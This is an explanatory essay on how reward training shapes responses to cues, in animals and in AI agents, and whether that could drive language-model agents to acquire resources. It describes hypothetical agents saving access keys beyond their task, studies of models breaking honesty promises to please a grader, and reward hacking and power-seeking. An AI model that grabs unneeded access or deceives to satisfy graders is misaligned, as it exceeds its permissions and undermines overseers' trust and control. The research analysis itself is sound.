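Some training methods for language models have the agent attempt the same task several times, then subtract the average reward from each attempt's reward. If every attempt earns a reward of 1, every difference is 0 and the rewards produce no update. If rewards vary by chance, individual updates can be nonzero, but they cancel on average.

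Under an omission schedule, the reward does depend on the action. If an agent that pecks 30% of the time earns 0 for pecking and 1 for holding back, with a baseline of 0, its preference for pecking changes by an average of 0.3 × 0 − 0.7 × 0.3 = −0.21, so training steadily discourages pecking. Training would also discourage an agent from visiting a lever if the time or energy spent on the trip reduced its reward.

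Policy-gradient training therefore does not produce the Pavlovian bonus that Dayan and colleagues had to add. But it also does not remove an existing tendency to approach when approaching does not reduce reward. If an agent learned to go to levers in an earlier task where doing so increased reward, this calculation gives no reason to expect the tendency to fade in a new task where approaching does not affect reward.

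### When predictions and actions share a network

The calculation covers only the part of training that adjusts actions. Many agents also learn to predict reward and use some of the same internal layers for predicting and acting. Learning what a cue predicts can then change what the agent does, even if its actions don't affect the reward.

A network with a single shared signal, h, is enough to show this. Suppose h is 1 when the agent sees the lever. The network predicts a reward of 0.5h, and its preference for approaching over staying away is 0.4h, which gives a 60% chance of approach. The true reward is 1. If training corrects the prediction by doubling h, the preference for approach also doubles, to 0.8, and the chance of approach rises to 69%. If the preference had been −0.4h, the same correction would have reduced the chance of approach from 40% to 31%.

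In general, each correction to the prediction changes the preference in proportion to:

prediction error × prediction's weight on h × action's weight on h

Sharing layers can therefore link expected reward to behaviour, but whether this favours approach depends on the network's existing weights. An agent that had often earned reward by approaching reward cues might have weights that favour approach, while random starting weights could favour or discourage it. Policy updates will counteract the resulting behaviour if it reduces reward, but otherwise they will not change it on average.

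Errors in a learned prediction can also bias the updates directly. An actor-critic evaluates an action partly by the critic's value for the situation that follows. Suppose the agent is in a situation worth 0.8, food will come wherever it goes, and γ is 1. If the critic wrongly values standing beside the lever at 0.9 and standing elsewhere at 0.7, approaching the lever produces an error of +0.1 and staying away produces −0.1. Training will then favour approach until the critic assigns both places the same value. The lever's value in Lesaint's model has a similar effect, but that bias can last because the tray keeps losing value between trials and the lever does not.

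### Agents with a built-in Pavlovian module

Engineers have recently added Pavlovian terms to artificial agents to try to make them learn faster. Guidi, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents*, simulated four robots searching a building for a radio beacon. The robots moved around a 24-by-36 grid with walls, doorways and areas without GPS. Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, describe the design more fully. Doorways served as positive cues because they could lead to a clear line of sight to the beacon, and areas without GPS served as negative cues.

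Each robot learned a value, Q, for every move in every square. A separate Pavlovian module learned a value, V, for each square, and the robot chose its moves by a softmax rule with the score:

score = Q(move) + β × g(move)

The term g is +|V| if the move enters a doorway from a place with no line of sight, −|V| if it enters an area without GPS, and 0 otherwise. The Pavlovian term's strength, β, was 1. Both papers explain that the term has to differ between moves because a value added equally to all of them would cancel out.

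The robots with the Pavlovian module learned faster. In Guidi and colleagues' simulations, repeated 60 times, these robots found the beacon efficiently much earlier in training than robots that used Q alone. In Shan and colleagues' version, robots that combined the module with planning settled on a good strategy after about 200 of the 1,200 training episodes, sooner than any of the alternatives. They also kept well clear of the areas without GPS, while robots that planned without the module passed along their edges.

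Shan and colleagues describe the result as analogous to Pavlovian-instrumental transfer, but the term in their algorithm pulls robots towards particular places, so it is closer to sign-tracking, though less spontaneous than in rats. The researchers chose which places would attract or repel the robots, and gave the robots eight points for entering a doorway from a place with no line of sight. The robots were therefore rewarded for going to the cue, whereas a rat gets no extra food for going to the lever.

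The doorways in these simulations were useful, so the results do not show what the robots would do if a doorway led away from the beacon or if entering it ended the search. The formula suggests that a doorway could keep attracting the robot after it stopped being useful. Because g depends on the size of V but not its sign, a doorway would keep its bonus even if the robot learned to expect a bad outcome there. The robot would avoid the doorway only once the difference in Q exceeded the bonus.

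## The argument that reward cues could drive resource acquisition in trained agents

The robots in those simulations approached doorways because engineers had added a term to their scores that favoured doorways. Most trained agents have no such term, and policy-gradient training does not, on average, create one when the reward is the same whatever the agent does. But a cue could still come to drive an agent's behaviour if responding to it helped the agent earn reward in training. The worry is that some of these cues are signs of money, computing power or access.

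The argument has four premises:

1. Training strengthens whatever computations came before reward, and these computations respond to features that accompanied reward.
2. Some of these features mark resources, such as passwords, budgets, access rights and spare computing power.
3. After training, the features still trigger the agent to acquire the resource, even when its task does not need it.
4. Repeated triggering adds up to power-seeking, although the agent has no stable utility function, meaning a fixed ranking of outcomes that guides all its choices.

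Suppose a company trains a language-model agent on thousands of programming tasks. Many of them require the agent to find an access key, a string of characters that unlocks a database. Later, someone asks the agent to correct the spelling in a document. The agent comes across a key in a nearby file and saves a copy, although it doesn't need a database to correct spelling. If it does this on many jobs, it could end up with access to most of the company's systems without having planned to.

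Reward cues could lead an agent to gather resources without planning to, whereas in a better-known argument, a capable agent gathers them because it works out that they would help with almost any goal.

### Where the first premise comes from

The first premise comes largely from the AI safety researcher Alex Turner. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward "chisels" habits of thought into an agent's network, and he disputes the common view that a capable agent trained with reward will end up wanting reward. If a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot was not thinking about the button, so the presses do not strengthen any thoughts about the button.

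The same essay points out that selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes along with reward. If an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for reaching the goal. In the argument about resources, access keys take the place of red objects.

Turner and Quintin Pope built this idea into shard theory, an account of how people and AI systems acquire values. A shard is a computation shaped by past rewards and activated by particular situations. On this view, the robot might have one shard that responds to rubbish and another that responds to a low battery, with no single goal behind both.

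Shard theory is close to the first premise, but neither it nor the essay contains the full argument. Turner expects a capable agent's shards to aim at outcomes and to use foresight. The robot would refuse to press its own reward button because it could predict that pressing it would make it stop caring about rubbish. A rat that gnaws a lever while its food is elsewhere shows no such foresight. The essay also covers only model-free policy-gradient training, and Turner notes that starting from a language model makes a difference that the essay does not analyse.

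Turner originally stated the first premise more broadly, claiming that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. A few months later, Turner acknowledged in a correction that this is not true in general, and revised the essay to claim only that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

Turner's *Intrinsic Power-Seeking* comes closer to the third premise. Many tasks involve gaining some form of power, so training will repeatedly strengthen the computations used to gain it. Turner thinks agents might therefore come to want power for its own sake as well as for practical reasons. In a paraphrased reply to a critic, Turner says the relevant circuits would be "just seeking power" rather than carrying out part of a larger plan. This still describes an agent that wants power, not one that collects a key because it has seen one.

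### Which features training strengthens

A feature can precede every reward without the agent learning to respond to it, because training does not, on average, favour an action that makes no difference to reward. The first premise therefore holds only for actions that were associated with more reward than the alternatives.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give this condition an exact form. They borrow the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. For a trait that an observer can score from the agent's output, such as whether it saved a key, the equation is:

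change in average trait = covariance of ω and s

Here s is how strongly an output shows the trait, and ω is the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Suppose an agent saves a key on half its attempts, so the average of s is 0.5. Attempts that save a key succeed more often, so training multiplies their probability by 1.2 and multiplies the probability of the others by 0.8. The covariance of s and ω is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, and the agent now saves a key 60% of the time, even if the reward function has no term for saving keys. If training had multiplied the probability of both kinds of attempt by the same factor, the covariance would have been 0.

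Soubki and colleagues tested the idea on a small language model with half a billion parameters. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint that "another person" had suggested a particular answer. The model earned reward only for correct answers, whether or not they matched the hint. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the training run, and some runs had no hints. They ran each version three times, for 100 training steps per run.

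They then asked 512 questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Changing the hint had almost no effect on models trained with less accurate hints or none. The sample question has four options, so a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, and these models would have gained nothing by using it.

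This is good evidence that training can make an agent depend on a feature that isn't part of the reward function, but weaker evidence that features become attractive in themselves. A hint that is right half the time is useful to a model that is bad at arithmetic, and nothing in the test indicated that the hints had become unreliable. A person who had learned to trust a colleague's suggestions might make the same mistake.

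The researchers also tracked 15 patterns of activity inside a larger language model while it trained on arithmetic word problems. Patterns initially associated with correct answers generally grew stronger, and those associated with wrong answers generally grew weaker. Most of this change came in the first three to five of the 20 training steps, though the model's accuracy kept improving for longer. A pattern's early link with reward therefore gave some indication of whether it would grow stronger, but not by how much. The equation explains changes only after they have happened.

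### Agents that pursue reward itself

A more basic objection to the first premise is that language models may learn to pursue reward itself. Turner's robot does not think about its reward button, but a language model learns a lot about rewards and graders (the automated systems that score its work) from text before anyone trains it with reward. Turner's essay gives the example of someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be. The reward strengthens that thought along with the person's other thoughts. Similarly, a language model that thinks about how its grader will score its work, and then scores well, could learn to think about this more often.

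Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found evidence that this happens. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that used reward to improve its abilities, without safety training. A model that wants to please its grader behaves the same as one that wants to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell these apart, the researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing tasks.

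Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In 14 other programming tests, the models also sided with the grader more often as training went on, while their preferences between other authorities changed much less.

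Before reading any documents, the late version had broken such promises at a rate close to the 87%, so the documents mainly made it more honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded. The results also do not show that the model is a "reward optimizer" in Turner's sense, meaning one that would choose reward over doing its job. Højmark and colleagues count any behaviour that depends on beliefs about the grader as reward-seeking, whether reward is the model's final goal or a means to something else.

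Even so, fixed reactions to features would not easily produce this result, because the task and the promise were the same for both copies and only their beliefs about what others wanted differed. If an agent treats access keys in the same way, it will save one when it believes the grader rewards this and leave it alone when it believes the opposite. The agent would then be using the key as information, much as a person might act on a job advertisement, rather than being driven by it as a cue.

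The evidence is consistent with agents both reasoning about graders and acting from habit. Højmark and colleagues stress that reward-seeking depends on the situation. They add that a model might think about graders during tasks that resemble its training but rely on simpler habits in ordinary conversation. The same agent could save a key by habit when the decision seems unimportant and reason about the grader when more seems to be at stake.

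### Why training may favour one motive over another

Different motives can produce the same rewarded behaviour, so an agent's motive cannot be identified from its reward record alone. In the behavioural selection model, as *Physics of RL* summarises it, a pattern of thought that goes with high reward will become more common during training. An agent that saves keys to please its grader, one that saves them for some long-term plan, and one that saves them whenever it sees them could all score perfectly on tasks that require keys, so training would not favour any of the three over the others.

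Small initial differences can then have large effects. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* points out that reward usually depends on an agent's actions, not its reasoning, and that training tends to amplify whichever strategies the agent tries first. If a language model starts out slightly more inclined to think about graders than to grab keys on sight, training may strengthen that inclination.

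*Physics of RL* presents a mathematical model in which an agent, on each attempt, either reasons about what will earn reward or relies on a rule of thumb suited to the task. The agent gets better at whichever approach it uses. With only one kind of task, reasoning about reward can displace the rule of thumb if it works better from the start or if the agent improves at it much faster.

An agent trained on many kinds of task can also apply what it learned in one to another. Skill at guessing what a grader wants might help with both programming and essay-writing, whereas a rule about database keys doesn't help with essays. If reasoning about reward starts with an advantage and carries over at least as well as the rules of thumb, adding more kinds of task favours it. It can replace them as the agent's main approach even if the agent hardly ever reasons that way at first, though the rarer it is,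 the more kinds of task are needed.

This is a problem for the argument about cues, because companies train their leading agents on very varied tasks. But resources are useful in many tasks too. A rule such as "save any access you come across" could help with programming, research and office work, so more varied training might spread this rule as well. *Physics of RL* notes that similar reasoning could apply to power-seeking, or to any other pattern that helps in enough of an agent's training. The article acknowledges that the model's assumptions are unrealistic. For example, in the model, an agent that reasons about reward gains nothing from getting better at the task itself, although it plainly should.

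In 2026, much of the discussion of AI motives turned to *fitness-seeking*, a broader category than reward-seeking. A fitness-seeker wants to do well in training and evaluation, or to be the version its developers deploy. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* excludes fixed behavioural patterns, such as always writing the expected answer into a program when a test contains an error, because they pose substantially different risks. Saving a key on sight would be such a pattern. Research on fitness-seeking therefore describes an alternative to the cue-driven agent more than a version of it.

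### Resources without appetite

The second premise, that some features mark resources, is easy to accept if it means only that an agent can recognise a password. But an agent could recognise a cue without being drawn to it, just as a rat can recognise a lever without wanting to bite it. In animals, dopamine helps make the cue attractive, and the state of the body changes how attractive it is from moment to moment. A language model has no body that could run short of salt and, as far as we know, no separate Pavlovian system.

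The argument needs neither. If saving keys helped the agent earn reward, ordinary training on actions is enough to make it save more of them. Layers shared between prediction and action could also link expecting success to saving keys, and neither route involves appetite.

The comparison with animals is much weaker, though, if agents have nothing like hunger, because general transfer in rats depends on hunger. There is then less reason to expect that seeing a password would also make an agent look for money or computing power. The agent would need to have learned something that passwords, budgets and spare computers have in common. Otherwise it would react to each separately, and only to the kinds that appeared in its training.

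An agent with no appetite also cannot become sated. If it saves keys because keys helped in training, it would keep saving them after the tenth, unless its training or instructions gave it a reason to stop.

### When reasoning could overrule the trigger

Unlike a rat, which can't be told that the lever no longer matters, a language model can read its instructions, work out that correcting spelling doesn't require a database, and leave the key alone. This kind of general reasoning seems the most likely reason that the third premise could fail even if the second is true.

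Much depends on whether training gave the agent a reason to be selective. Suppose 60% of training tasks need a key, finishing a task earns a reward of 1, and saving a key reduces the reward by 0.1 because it takes time.

| What the agent does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Never saves a key | 0.40 |
| Always saves a key | 0.90 |
| Saves a key only when the task needs one | 0.94 |

Learning to save keys raises the agent's reward by 0.50, but learning when not to save them adds only another 0.04. If there were no penalty for saving a key, being selective would add nothing. Training could therefore produce an agent that can tell when it needs a key but rarely checks. If the penalty for saving any key, needed or not, were 0.5 instead of 0.1, always saving would earn only 0.50 and being selective would earn 0.70, so training would do much more to teach the agent when to save a key.

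People can know that a cue is useless and still respond to it, as they do in the task where looking at a coloured circle cancels the money. But a glance takes a fraction of a second, while an agent that copies a key may write out several steps of reasoning first, which gives it more chances to stop. Developers also test their agents and retrain those that misbehave. Testing and retraining should remove the more obvious cases, though an extra key saved during an otherwise successful job is easy to miss.

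A different objection, from a critic of *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, is that taking more than a task needs may be good judgement. A little spare computing power is like insurance. It usually turns out to be unnecessary, but an agent that never prepared for problems would be a poor one. The critic adds that every plan ends in steps that no one thinks about. A muscle contracts automatically when the signal comes, but the movement still serves the person's purpose.

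The objection is a good reply to anyone who treats every unneeded acquisition as a sign of a new drive. It is weaker when the agent knows that a resource can never be useful, because the agent then has no reason to acquire it as insurance. Another commenter suggests a middle position, in which an agent has practical reasons for gathering resources but consistently overestimates how much it needs because acquiring them has so often worked before. This is the most plausible form of the third premise, since it requires only a bias in the agent's judgement and no separate system that takes over its behaviour.

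### Whether small acquisitions add up

An agent could save unnecessary keys for years without becoming powerful. How much it accumulates depends on how often it acquires resources, how long they last and whether they carry over between tasks. Suppose it saves an unnecessary key on 2% of its tasks. If every key stays valid, it will have about 20 after 1,000 tasks and 200 after 10,000. If each key expires after 50 tasks, it will have about one at any time.

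An agent could also gain access without using it. If it reacts to keys one at a time, it might never combine two of them to reach a third system, hide what it has, or resist when someone takes it away. Those are the behaviours that make power-seeking dangerous, and they seem to need planning.

Mathematical work on power-seeking supports concern about agents that adapt their choices to their goals more than concern about agents that react to cues. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves that in environments with certain symmetries, the best strategies for most goals tend to seek power, for example by keeping options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends this to agents that do not make the best possible choices, provided their decision-making is "retargetable", which roughly means that changing a setting, such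 as the goal, can redirect it to many different outcomes. An agent that saves a key regardless of its goal is not retargetable in this respect, even if different training would have given it different habits.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds another reason for doubt. It argues that many fitness-seeking agents would be unambitious and, in a sense, selfish. Each running copy would care about its own current task, and might report another copy's misbehaviour if that earned it a reward. Copies that merely react to keys would have even less shared purpose, so nothing would lead them to pool what they collected.

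The same article explains that this could change if one copy adopted an ambitious goal, perhaps by chance or because someone gave it an ambitious task, and passed it to others through shared memory, shared text or continued learning. That might need to happen only once. An agent with a plan, or a human attacker, could then use the keys that other copies had saved by habit.

This makes unnecessary acquisition a security problem, but it does not support the fourth premise as stated, because the danger would come from a planner using what had accumulated, not from the accumulation itself. Accumulation alone would support only a weaker version of the premise, that an organisation could find its agents holding far more access than anyone had decided to give them.

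### Telling the explanations apart

An agent that saves an unnecessary key might be responding to a cue, but there are other explanations. It might be carrying out a plan, or repeating a routine out of habit because the situation is familiar. It might also have a misgeneralized goal, meaning that it learned to pursue something that matched the reward in training but differs from what its developers intended, such as having as many keys as possible.

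It might also be reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, formally defines this as improving an agent's score on an imperfect measure in a way that makes its performance worse by the true standard. A company that scored agents partly on how many systems they could reach might encourage unnecessary access in this way. The definition covers rewards and results regardless of what happens inside the agent, so an agent could hack its reward by planning, by habit or by responding to a cue.

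The explanations predict different behavior after three changes. Suppose keys always came in files with a bright warning label during training, so the label became the cue. An experimenter could remove the label but leave a usable key in the file. They could keep the label but tell the agent that the key has permanently expired. Or they could keep both the label and a usable key, and give the agent a new kind of task that needs no key.

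| Explanation | No label, but the key still works | Label present, but the key is useless | New task that needs no key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a cue | Saves fewer keys | Keeps saving them, at least at first | Still saves them when it sees the label |
| Planned acquisition | Looks for a key if one would help | Stops once it understands that the key is useless | Saves one only if it expects to use it later |
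| Habit | Continues if the rest of the situation is familiar | Continues in familiar situations | Mostly stops if the situation is unfamiliar |
| Reward hacking | Continues if saving keys still raises its score | Continues only if useless keys still count | Depends on what the new task rewards |
| Misgeneralized goal of having keys | Searches for keys without the label | Continues if expired keys count towards the goal | Continues, and may go out of its way to find more |

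The second test adapts devaluation to agents. The agent has to know that the key is useless, because a cautious planner might keep a key that could still be useful. As in the rat tests, the agent should receive no reward for its choices, though this matters less for the many agents that stop learning from reward when training ends.

The table assumes that each agent has only one motive. A planner may also use the label to find keys, and would then save fewer keys without it because it overlooked some. To rule this out, the experimenter could tell every agent where the unlabelled key is. A planner that needs the key should then take it, while an agent that depends on the label should still take it less often.

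Habit is harder to separate from a response to a cue, because the label may be part of what makes a situation familiar. A transfer experiment would help. The experimenter would first teach the agent that the label predicts a reward it receives whatever it does, and separately train it to request computing power in tasks without the label. If showing the label later made the agent request more computing power than it needed, a habit of saving labelled keys could not explain it. The experimenter would also have to check that the agent had not taken the label as a hint that requests would now be rewarded. The same problem makes specific transfer in people hard to interpret.

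## What small reinforcement-learning agents do with objects linked to reward

Small agents that learn to play simple video games can't read instructions or reason about graders, so they show more directly what reward training does on its own. In the experiments below, researchers train an agent to collect a reward in one set of levels, then move the reward or change the objects around it to find out what the agent learned to pursue.

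### A coin that agents ran past

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was ten points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level.

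Although the coin had accompanied every reward, it hardly attracted the agents. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way reached the moved coin only 3.6 percentage points more often than an agent that ignored coins would by accident. Even this difference could have come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. During training, running right earned as much reward as heading for the coin, so the agent had no reason to learn about the coin itself. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made Langosco's agents much more likely to go for it.

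These agents were actor-critics. The critic gave the end of the level a high value whether or not a coin was there, and the highest value came just before the final wall. When the researchers made this wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases. If the agent had been drawn to the place its critic valued most, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

In the sign-tracking models by Dayan and Lesaint, a stored value attracts the animal. The critic's values had no such effect here, because the critic only guides training and does not choose actions.

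### More keys than chests

In another of Langosco's experiments, agents moved through mazes containing keys and chests. Each chest took one key to open, and only opening chests earned reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agents collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the detours to get them delayed the reward.

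*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which rebuilt the task, points out that a short detour to collect several keys can be worthwhile if it lets the agent open later chests sooner. Collecting more keys than there are chests has no such benefit. But during training there were always more chests than keys, so an agent that took every key never ended up with a useless one. As with the agent that saved access keys, training gave it little reason to be selective.

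The game displayed the collected keys in a corner of the screen. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach these pictures and left the remaining chests unopened. It may simply have mistaken the pictures for keys in the maze.

A language model can be distracted in a similar way. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model picked up a useless key in 17% of its runs through a grid, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

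### Finding the cheese inside a network

The coin and key experiments recorded only what agents did. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internal workings of another of Langosco's agents, a network with 3.5 million adjustable numbers that had learned to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner.

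The researchers studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71% of them. Three distances predicted its choice 82% of the time. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. Even when the number of steps was the same, the network was more likely to pursue cheese that was closer in a straight line. This is a little like Köhler's dogs, which got stuck at a fence when the food behind it was near, except that the network still found its way around the walls.

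About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 small maps of the maze. The researchers moved the cheese, watched how the maps changed, and found 11 that marked where the cheese was. To test whether these maps affected behaviour, they replaced the activity in all 11 with activity recorded in a different maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

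The researchers could also steer the network by raising a single number in one map, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage. The network often went to the place the number represented instead of to the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese steered the network better than editing the 11 maps did, so those maps carried only part of the cheese signal.

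In a further test, the researchers recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without cheese and took the difference, which they called the "cheese vector". Subtracting it from the activity made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it made no difference.

These edits show that the network uses the cheese signal to decide where to go, but not that the signal makes cheese attractive, because changing where the network registers the cheese would have the same effect. Someone who hears that a bakery has moved will walk to the new address without wanting bread any more than before. Mini and colleagues report that subtracting the vector often had the same effect as stopping the network from detecting the cheese. Adding the vector had no effect comparable to that of amphetamine, which made rats work harder during a cue that had not changed.

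### Preferences across 276 pairs of objects

The most systematic evidence comes from Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their agents moved through small mazes to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross. They gained 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other step. Some agents had one stage of training, and others had a second stage with a new goal. Of the 298 agents, 108 saw no object except the goal in training. The other 190 had training sequences that also included a distractor, an object that did not affect the reward.

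After training, the researchers tested every agent with all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some in colours or shapes that had never been goals. They ran each pair 100 times and recorded which object the agent reached first, if either. Training had not required any consistent preference between such objects.

To see whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. The difference between two scores set the chance that the agent would choose one object over the other. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict choices in the rest. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object 89.7% of the time, not counting near-ties.

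The agents' choices were therefore mostly consistent, but this does not mean they planned or compared outcomes. A tendency to approach red objects and a stronger tendency to approach crosses would also produce a consistent ranking of objects.

Three patterns stood out among the 108 agents trained without distractors:

- **Some features mattered more than others.** Shape usually had more influence than colour, and crosses had the most. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red objects. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.
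- **Early preferences lasted.** An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds.
- **A feature that agents already valued hindered learning about a new one.** Some agents learned to pursue a red object of another shape before training on a red cross. They came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than agents trained only on the red cross did.

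### Blocking and the Rescorla-Wagner rule

The last pattern resembles blocking, in which a rat that already expects food after a light learns little about a sound added later. Rats that get the light and sound together from the start do learn about the sound, so the earlier training with the light must prevent that learning.

The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule in 1972 that explains the effect:

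change in a cue's value = learning rate × cue's salience × (reward − total value of all cues present)

Salience is how noticeable the cue is. If the reward is worth 1 and the light already has a value of 1, the bracket is 0 and the sound gains no value. If the light and sound appear together from the start and are equally salient, each ends up with a value of 0.5. If the light is four times as salient, it ends up with 0.8 and the sound with 0.2, an effect called overshadowing. The bracket is the prediction error from temporal-difference learning when nothing follows the reward.

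Brown and Young developed a similar model, which they call *latent policy gradients*. It predicts an agent's preferences from its training history without looking inside its network. An object's value, v, is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. The chance that the agent pursues a goal when it is the only object present is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

The model then simulates training. In each step, it changes the feature values slightly to increase:

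P + τ × h(P)

Here h(P) measures how unpredictable the choice is, and is largest when P is one half. The number τ (tau) allows for agents that do not pursue their goal perfectly. In a simplified version where learning about one feature doesn't affect any other, each step of training on a goal gives:

change in a feature's value ∝ feature's salience × (1 − τv) × P(1 − P)

As in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the features of an object share one limit, and learning stops when their total value, v, reaches 1/τ. Brown and Young's best estimate of τ was about 0.7, which puts the limit at about 1.4. The table shows what happens if all features start at 0 and are equally salient.

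| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

When the second stage starts, the red cross is already worth 0.70 because it is red. Red and the cross shape then share the remaining 0.70, so the shape gains only half of what it would have gained without the earlier training. The diamond keeps its value because it no longer appears.

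The full model also estimates each feature's salience and lets learning about one feature affect the others. Its estimates imply that training on a red cross puts about two thirds of the value on the shape, while training on a red diamond puts slightly more value on the colour than on the shape, as we would expect from overshadowing.

The model uses the same 57 settings for all 298 agents. Brown and Young measured the mismatch between its predictions and the agents' choices, with 0 meaning a perfect match. The model scored 0.15, random guessing scored 0.37, and a version that used only the last stage of training scored 0.20. With settings estimated only from agents that had one stage of training, the model still predicted the choices of agents with two stages far better than guessing did. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order had only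 a small effect on average.

The agents show partial blocking at most. They cannot see red without a shape, so some of the value always goes to the shape, whereas a rat can learn about a light on its own. Learning also stops for different reasons. The rat stops learning because the food no longer surprises it. In Brown and Young's model, an agent that already goes for red will usually reach the red cross anyway, so it has little to gain from learning about the shape. Some agents' rewards did not drop when the second stage began, because the new goal had a feature they already pursued.

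Networks can also become worse at learning anything new after long training, a related effect that Brown and Young mention. This alone would not explain the result, because all the agents they compared had been trained in two stages. Agents learned much less about the new feature when the two goals had a feature in common than when they had none. But each agent came from a single training run, and all used the same kind of network in the same kind of maze. The greater influence of shape may therefore be specific to networks of this kind.

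### How close this comes to sign-tracking

A sign-tracking rat gets its pellets whether or not it approaches the lever, but the agents in the coin, cheese and coloured-shape experiments got a reward only by reaching the object. They could therefore have learned to approach the object as an ordinary instrumental action and kept doing so in new mazes.

Of these objects, keys are the most similar to the lever in rat experiments. A key earned no reward itself but came before reward, and agents kept pursuing keys even when they were useless. However, an agent had to pick up a key before it could open a chest, so the attraction may again be instrumental, or it could reflect a misgeneralized goal of having keys.

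The lasting preference for a blue diamond is weaker evidence because no blue objects or diamonds appeared in the second stage, so the agent had no chance to learn that they no longer brought a reward. An extinction test would have to show the agent blue diamonds without rewarding it for reaching them.

An omission test could separate instrumental learning from sign-tracking more directly. In the first stage, a red cross would appear shortly before a reward that arrived regardless of where the agent went. In the second, touching the cross would cancel the reward. The agent would have to keep learning throughout, or it could not learn the new rule.

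Policy-gradient training should not, on average, teach an agent to approach the cross in the first stage, and should discourage touching it in the second. If many separately trained agents began to approach the cross and kept touching it even when this reduced their reward, their behavior would be much closer to that of pigeons. Brown and Young's agents would suit this test because they use the same layers to predict reward and choose actions, which might cause such an attraction.

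Devaluation is harder to test in these agents because their only input is a picture of the maze. If an experimenter switched off learning and made the coin worthless, nothing in the picture or the network would change, so the agent would behave as before. This would look like a habit, but the agent would have received no information about the coin's new value. One solution is to add a gauge to the screen that shows how much each kind of object is currently worth. After training the agent with many gauge readings, the experimenter could test it on a new combination of reading and object. The test with surplus keys is a partial version of this, since the picture showed that there were too few chests for the keys.

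None of the coin, key, cheese or coloured-shape experiments included an omission schedule or a full devaluation test. Researchers have run such tests on simulated learners, but mainly to model habits in animals. In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, a simulated learner changed its behaviour immediately after devaluation when it had been trained for 40 trials, but not when it had been trained for 240. The researchers built separate habitual and goal-directed systems into the learner, so the result does not show that an ordinary agent would develop habits this way.

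In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022) used policy-gradient methods to train an agent with two networks, keeping one as simple as possible. Their simulations of animal habits include an omission test, but it tests a learned action, not approach to a cue. In another simulation, the agent learned to go to whichever of two places a signal indicated. When the researchers removed the more complex network, the agent ignored the signal and always went to the place that had been the goal more often, a habit that doesn't require any attraction to the signal.

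In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a fuller devaluation test, much like the one with mice, which would compare two copies of the same agent, one trained briefly and the other for much longer. They warn that an agent could solve such a simple task in many ways, so its behaviour alone would reveal little. If they could find a part of the network that links the cue directly to the response, they would therefore also silence it and see whether the agent began to take the outcome's new value into account. Mini and colleagues' edits show that researchers can intervene in a maze network this precisely. Finding a part that makes the cheese attractive, rather than one that records where it is, would be harder.

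## Cues and resource acquisition in language-model agents

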